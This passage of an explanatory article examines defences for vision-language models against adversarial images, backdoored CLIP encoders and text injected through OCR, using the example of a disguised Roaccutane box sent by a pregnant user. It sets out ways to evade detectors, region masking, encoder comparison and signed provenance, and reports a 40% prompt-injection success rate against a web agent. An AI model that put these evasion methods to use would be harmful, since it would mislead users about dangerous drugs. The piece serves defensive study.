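| SelfGuard | Jailbreaks | AUC of 0.977 to 0.982 | Left to future work |

The scores aren't comparable, because the detectors faced different attacks. When Zhong and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on LLaVA-1.6, its AUC was only 0.72 for prompt injections and 0.83 for jailbreaks. This is unsurprising, since an image can carry a hidden instruction and still get an accurate caption. SelfGuard did well on jailbreak images made with PGD, with an AUC of at least 0.96, but it could miss a photograph that CLIP falsely represents as juice, because juice fits a parent's question and resembles no harmful concept.

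DE-FIVE's Fourier score is the only one of these signals that doesn't pass through an encoder, and it had an AUC of about 0.87 on its own. An attacker who knew about it could add a term to the PGD objective that keeps the balance of detail normal. The combined score may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the weighting that worked best for each type of attack, and the prompt injection test had only 25 harmless images.

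MirrorCheck is the only detector of the three with results against an adaptive attacker. With seven or more comparison encoders, it remained over 98% accurate against an attacker who knew the whole system. But the test used only ten pairs. If a detector catches ten out of ten independent attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The attack also had to approximate the step from caption to picture, and a better approximation might succeed more often. Attackers have broken many detectors that first scored well, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* that defences often lag behind new attacks.

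False alarms are a problem even without an adaptive attacker. MirrorCheck was 85% accurate on LLaVA in a test where half the images were altered. If it is equally accurate on altered and unaltered images, and attackers alter 100 of every 100,000 photographs, it would catch 85 of the altered ones and raise 14,985 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 177 would be genuine. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 20% of harmless requests in a test that used unusually long, complex or formulaic questions.

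### Testing an encoder region by region

If a backdoor has a small trigger, covering the trigger can switch the backdoor off. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, use this in a method called CLIPGuard. It divides an image into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the representation moves:

Δᵢ = ‖f(x with cell i covered) − f(x)‖

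A large shift marks a suspicious area. A second program outlines the shapes in that area, and a third replaces each shape with plausible background. If removing a shape changes the representation a lot and makes the image much less similar to its predicted labels, CLIPGuard treats the shape as a trigger and leaves it out. The encoder then processes the cleaned image.

CLIPGuard uses the tampered encoder itself, but gets new information by running it on changed copies of the image. It can also correct the perception instead of only raising an alarm. The researchers tested seven kinds of trigger on two sets of photographs. On average, the attack success rate fell from 97–98% to 3–4%, while accuracy on clean images dropped by three to six percentage points.

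The reported tests don't include an attacker who designed the trigger around the defence. Such an attacker could repeat the trigger across the image, so that covering one copy would change little. BadVision's trigger is already a faint pattern over the whole image. The nearest equivalent in these tests, a semi-transparent overlay, still worked about 6% of the time after cleaning, more often than the other traditional triggers.

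CLIPGuard could also create a safety risk by removing something real. A skull and crossbones on a bottle is a small shape, but it greatly changes what the picture means. If CLIPGuard misclassified it as a trigger, it would paint over the warning and pass on a picture of what looks like an ordinary bottle.

### Comparing different encoders

An encoder from another publisher is a good check on a backdoor, because the attacker trained only one set of weights to respond to the trigger. But many developers build on the same published encoders, so two models with different names can contain the same backdoor. A faint trigger may also have some effect on a clean encoder, since BadVision starts from a pattern that already pushes such an encoder towards the target.

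Comparison is a weaker defence against altered images, which often fool several encoders at once. As a baseline for MirrorCheck, Fares and colleagues gave each image to five vision-language models and flagged it when their answers differed too much. This was right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using CLIP to check whether the image matched the caption scored 51% to 62%. Comparing models' answers can cause false alarms when they describe an ordinary photograph quite differently, and can miss an attack that leads them all to the same false description.

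In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against a CLIP encoder and 39% of the time against InternViT. If both rates come from the same images, between 21% and 39% of the images fooled both encoders. An attacker who expected a comparison of the two encoders could raise that share by designing the attack against InternViT as well. Even an outside service may not be an independent check, since the ETH Zurich disguises also misled reverse image search.

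### Reading the label

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts printed letters in an image into text. An OCR program might read "Roaccutane" on a box that the vision encoder represents as a pregnancy supplement. The ETH Zurich drug test showed that printed text is hard to disguise. But OCR programs are usually neural networks too, so an attacker can try to fool both the OCR program and the vision encoder with one perturbation.

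The label may also be wrong. If somebody pours weedkiller into a juice bottle, an OCR program will correctly read a label that no longer matches the contents. The vision encoder may offer little help, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite evidence that printed words can dominate CLIP's interpretation even when the object itself is clear.

OCR also lets an attacker put text into the model's input. In the web agent study, text that a seller added to his listing got GPT-4o to do what the attacker wanted in 40% of tasks, even though every task required looking at the screenshot. It would be safer for a program to search the OCR output for names on a fixed list of medicines and pass only a matching name to the model.

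### Checking where the image came from

Signed provenance checks the file without interpreting the image. A camera computes a short fingerprint of the pixels, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the camera maker's public key. If an attacker has changed even one pixel after signing, the hashes no longer match. Because this check uses no encoder, it detects an adversarial perturbation however well the perturbation fools encoders.

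However, a missing or broken signature proves little. Many cameras don't sign their pictures, and websites often compress images or strip the attached data for ordinary reasons. A service that rejected every unsigned photograph would turn away many honest users.

A valid signature shows only that a particular device recorded these pixels, so it can't reveal that the label on a photographed bottle is false. An attacker could display an altered image on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, and the attack would work if the perturbation survived. A signature also doesn't protect against a backdoored encoder, which can respond to a sticker in a genuine, correctly signed photograph.

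### Requiring agreement before a risky answer

A specification could turn these separate signals into a rule the model can apply. For medicines, the rule might read:

Before saying that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, the model should confirm its name from two sources that do not share an encoder. If the sources disagree, or only one is available, the model should not say the medicine is safe, and should ask the user to type the name on the box.

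Suppose a pregnant woman sends a photograph of Roaccutane that an attacker has disguised as the supplement Natalben. An OCR program reads the box separately, and another program puts both names into the model's context as text. The table shows what the rule requires in this case and three others.

| Case | Vision encoder | OCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise fools only the encoder | Natalben | Roaccutane | The model asks for the name |
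| Disguise fools both | Natalben | Natalben | The model wrongly says it is safe |
| Label is out of view | Natalben | No name | The model asks for the name |
| Genuine Natalben | Natalben | Natalben | The model correctly says it is safe |

In the first case, deliberation can help because the conflict is now in the text. The model only has to recognise that the names differ and follow the rule, without working out which source is right. It can also warn the woman straight away that the box may contain a drug that causes severe birth defects, since a warning shouldn't need two sources. When she types "Roaccutane", the model has the fact it needs to apply the rest of its policy.

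A separate program should compare the names and block a reassuring answer if they differ. Wu and colleagues' agent had conflicting evidence and instructions to act on it, but the instructions had no effect until the comparison became a separate step. The model's chain of thought can't serve as the second source because it depends on the same representation as the answer. Comparing a robot's plan with its movements failed to expose altered camera images for the same reason.

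To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 users send photographs that appear to show Natalben, but 100 actually show disguised Roaccutane. Without the rule, all 100 of those users get false reassurance. If the disguise also fools the OCR program in 20 cases, the rule catches the other 80. If OCR fails to find the right name on 5% of the 9,900 genuine boxes, another 495 users have to type the name unnecessarily. An attacker who designs the disguise to fool OCR as well might get 90 of the 100 past the rule. Asking all 10,000 users to type the name would stop those 90 too.
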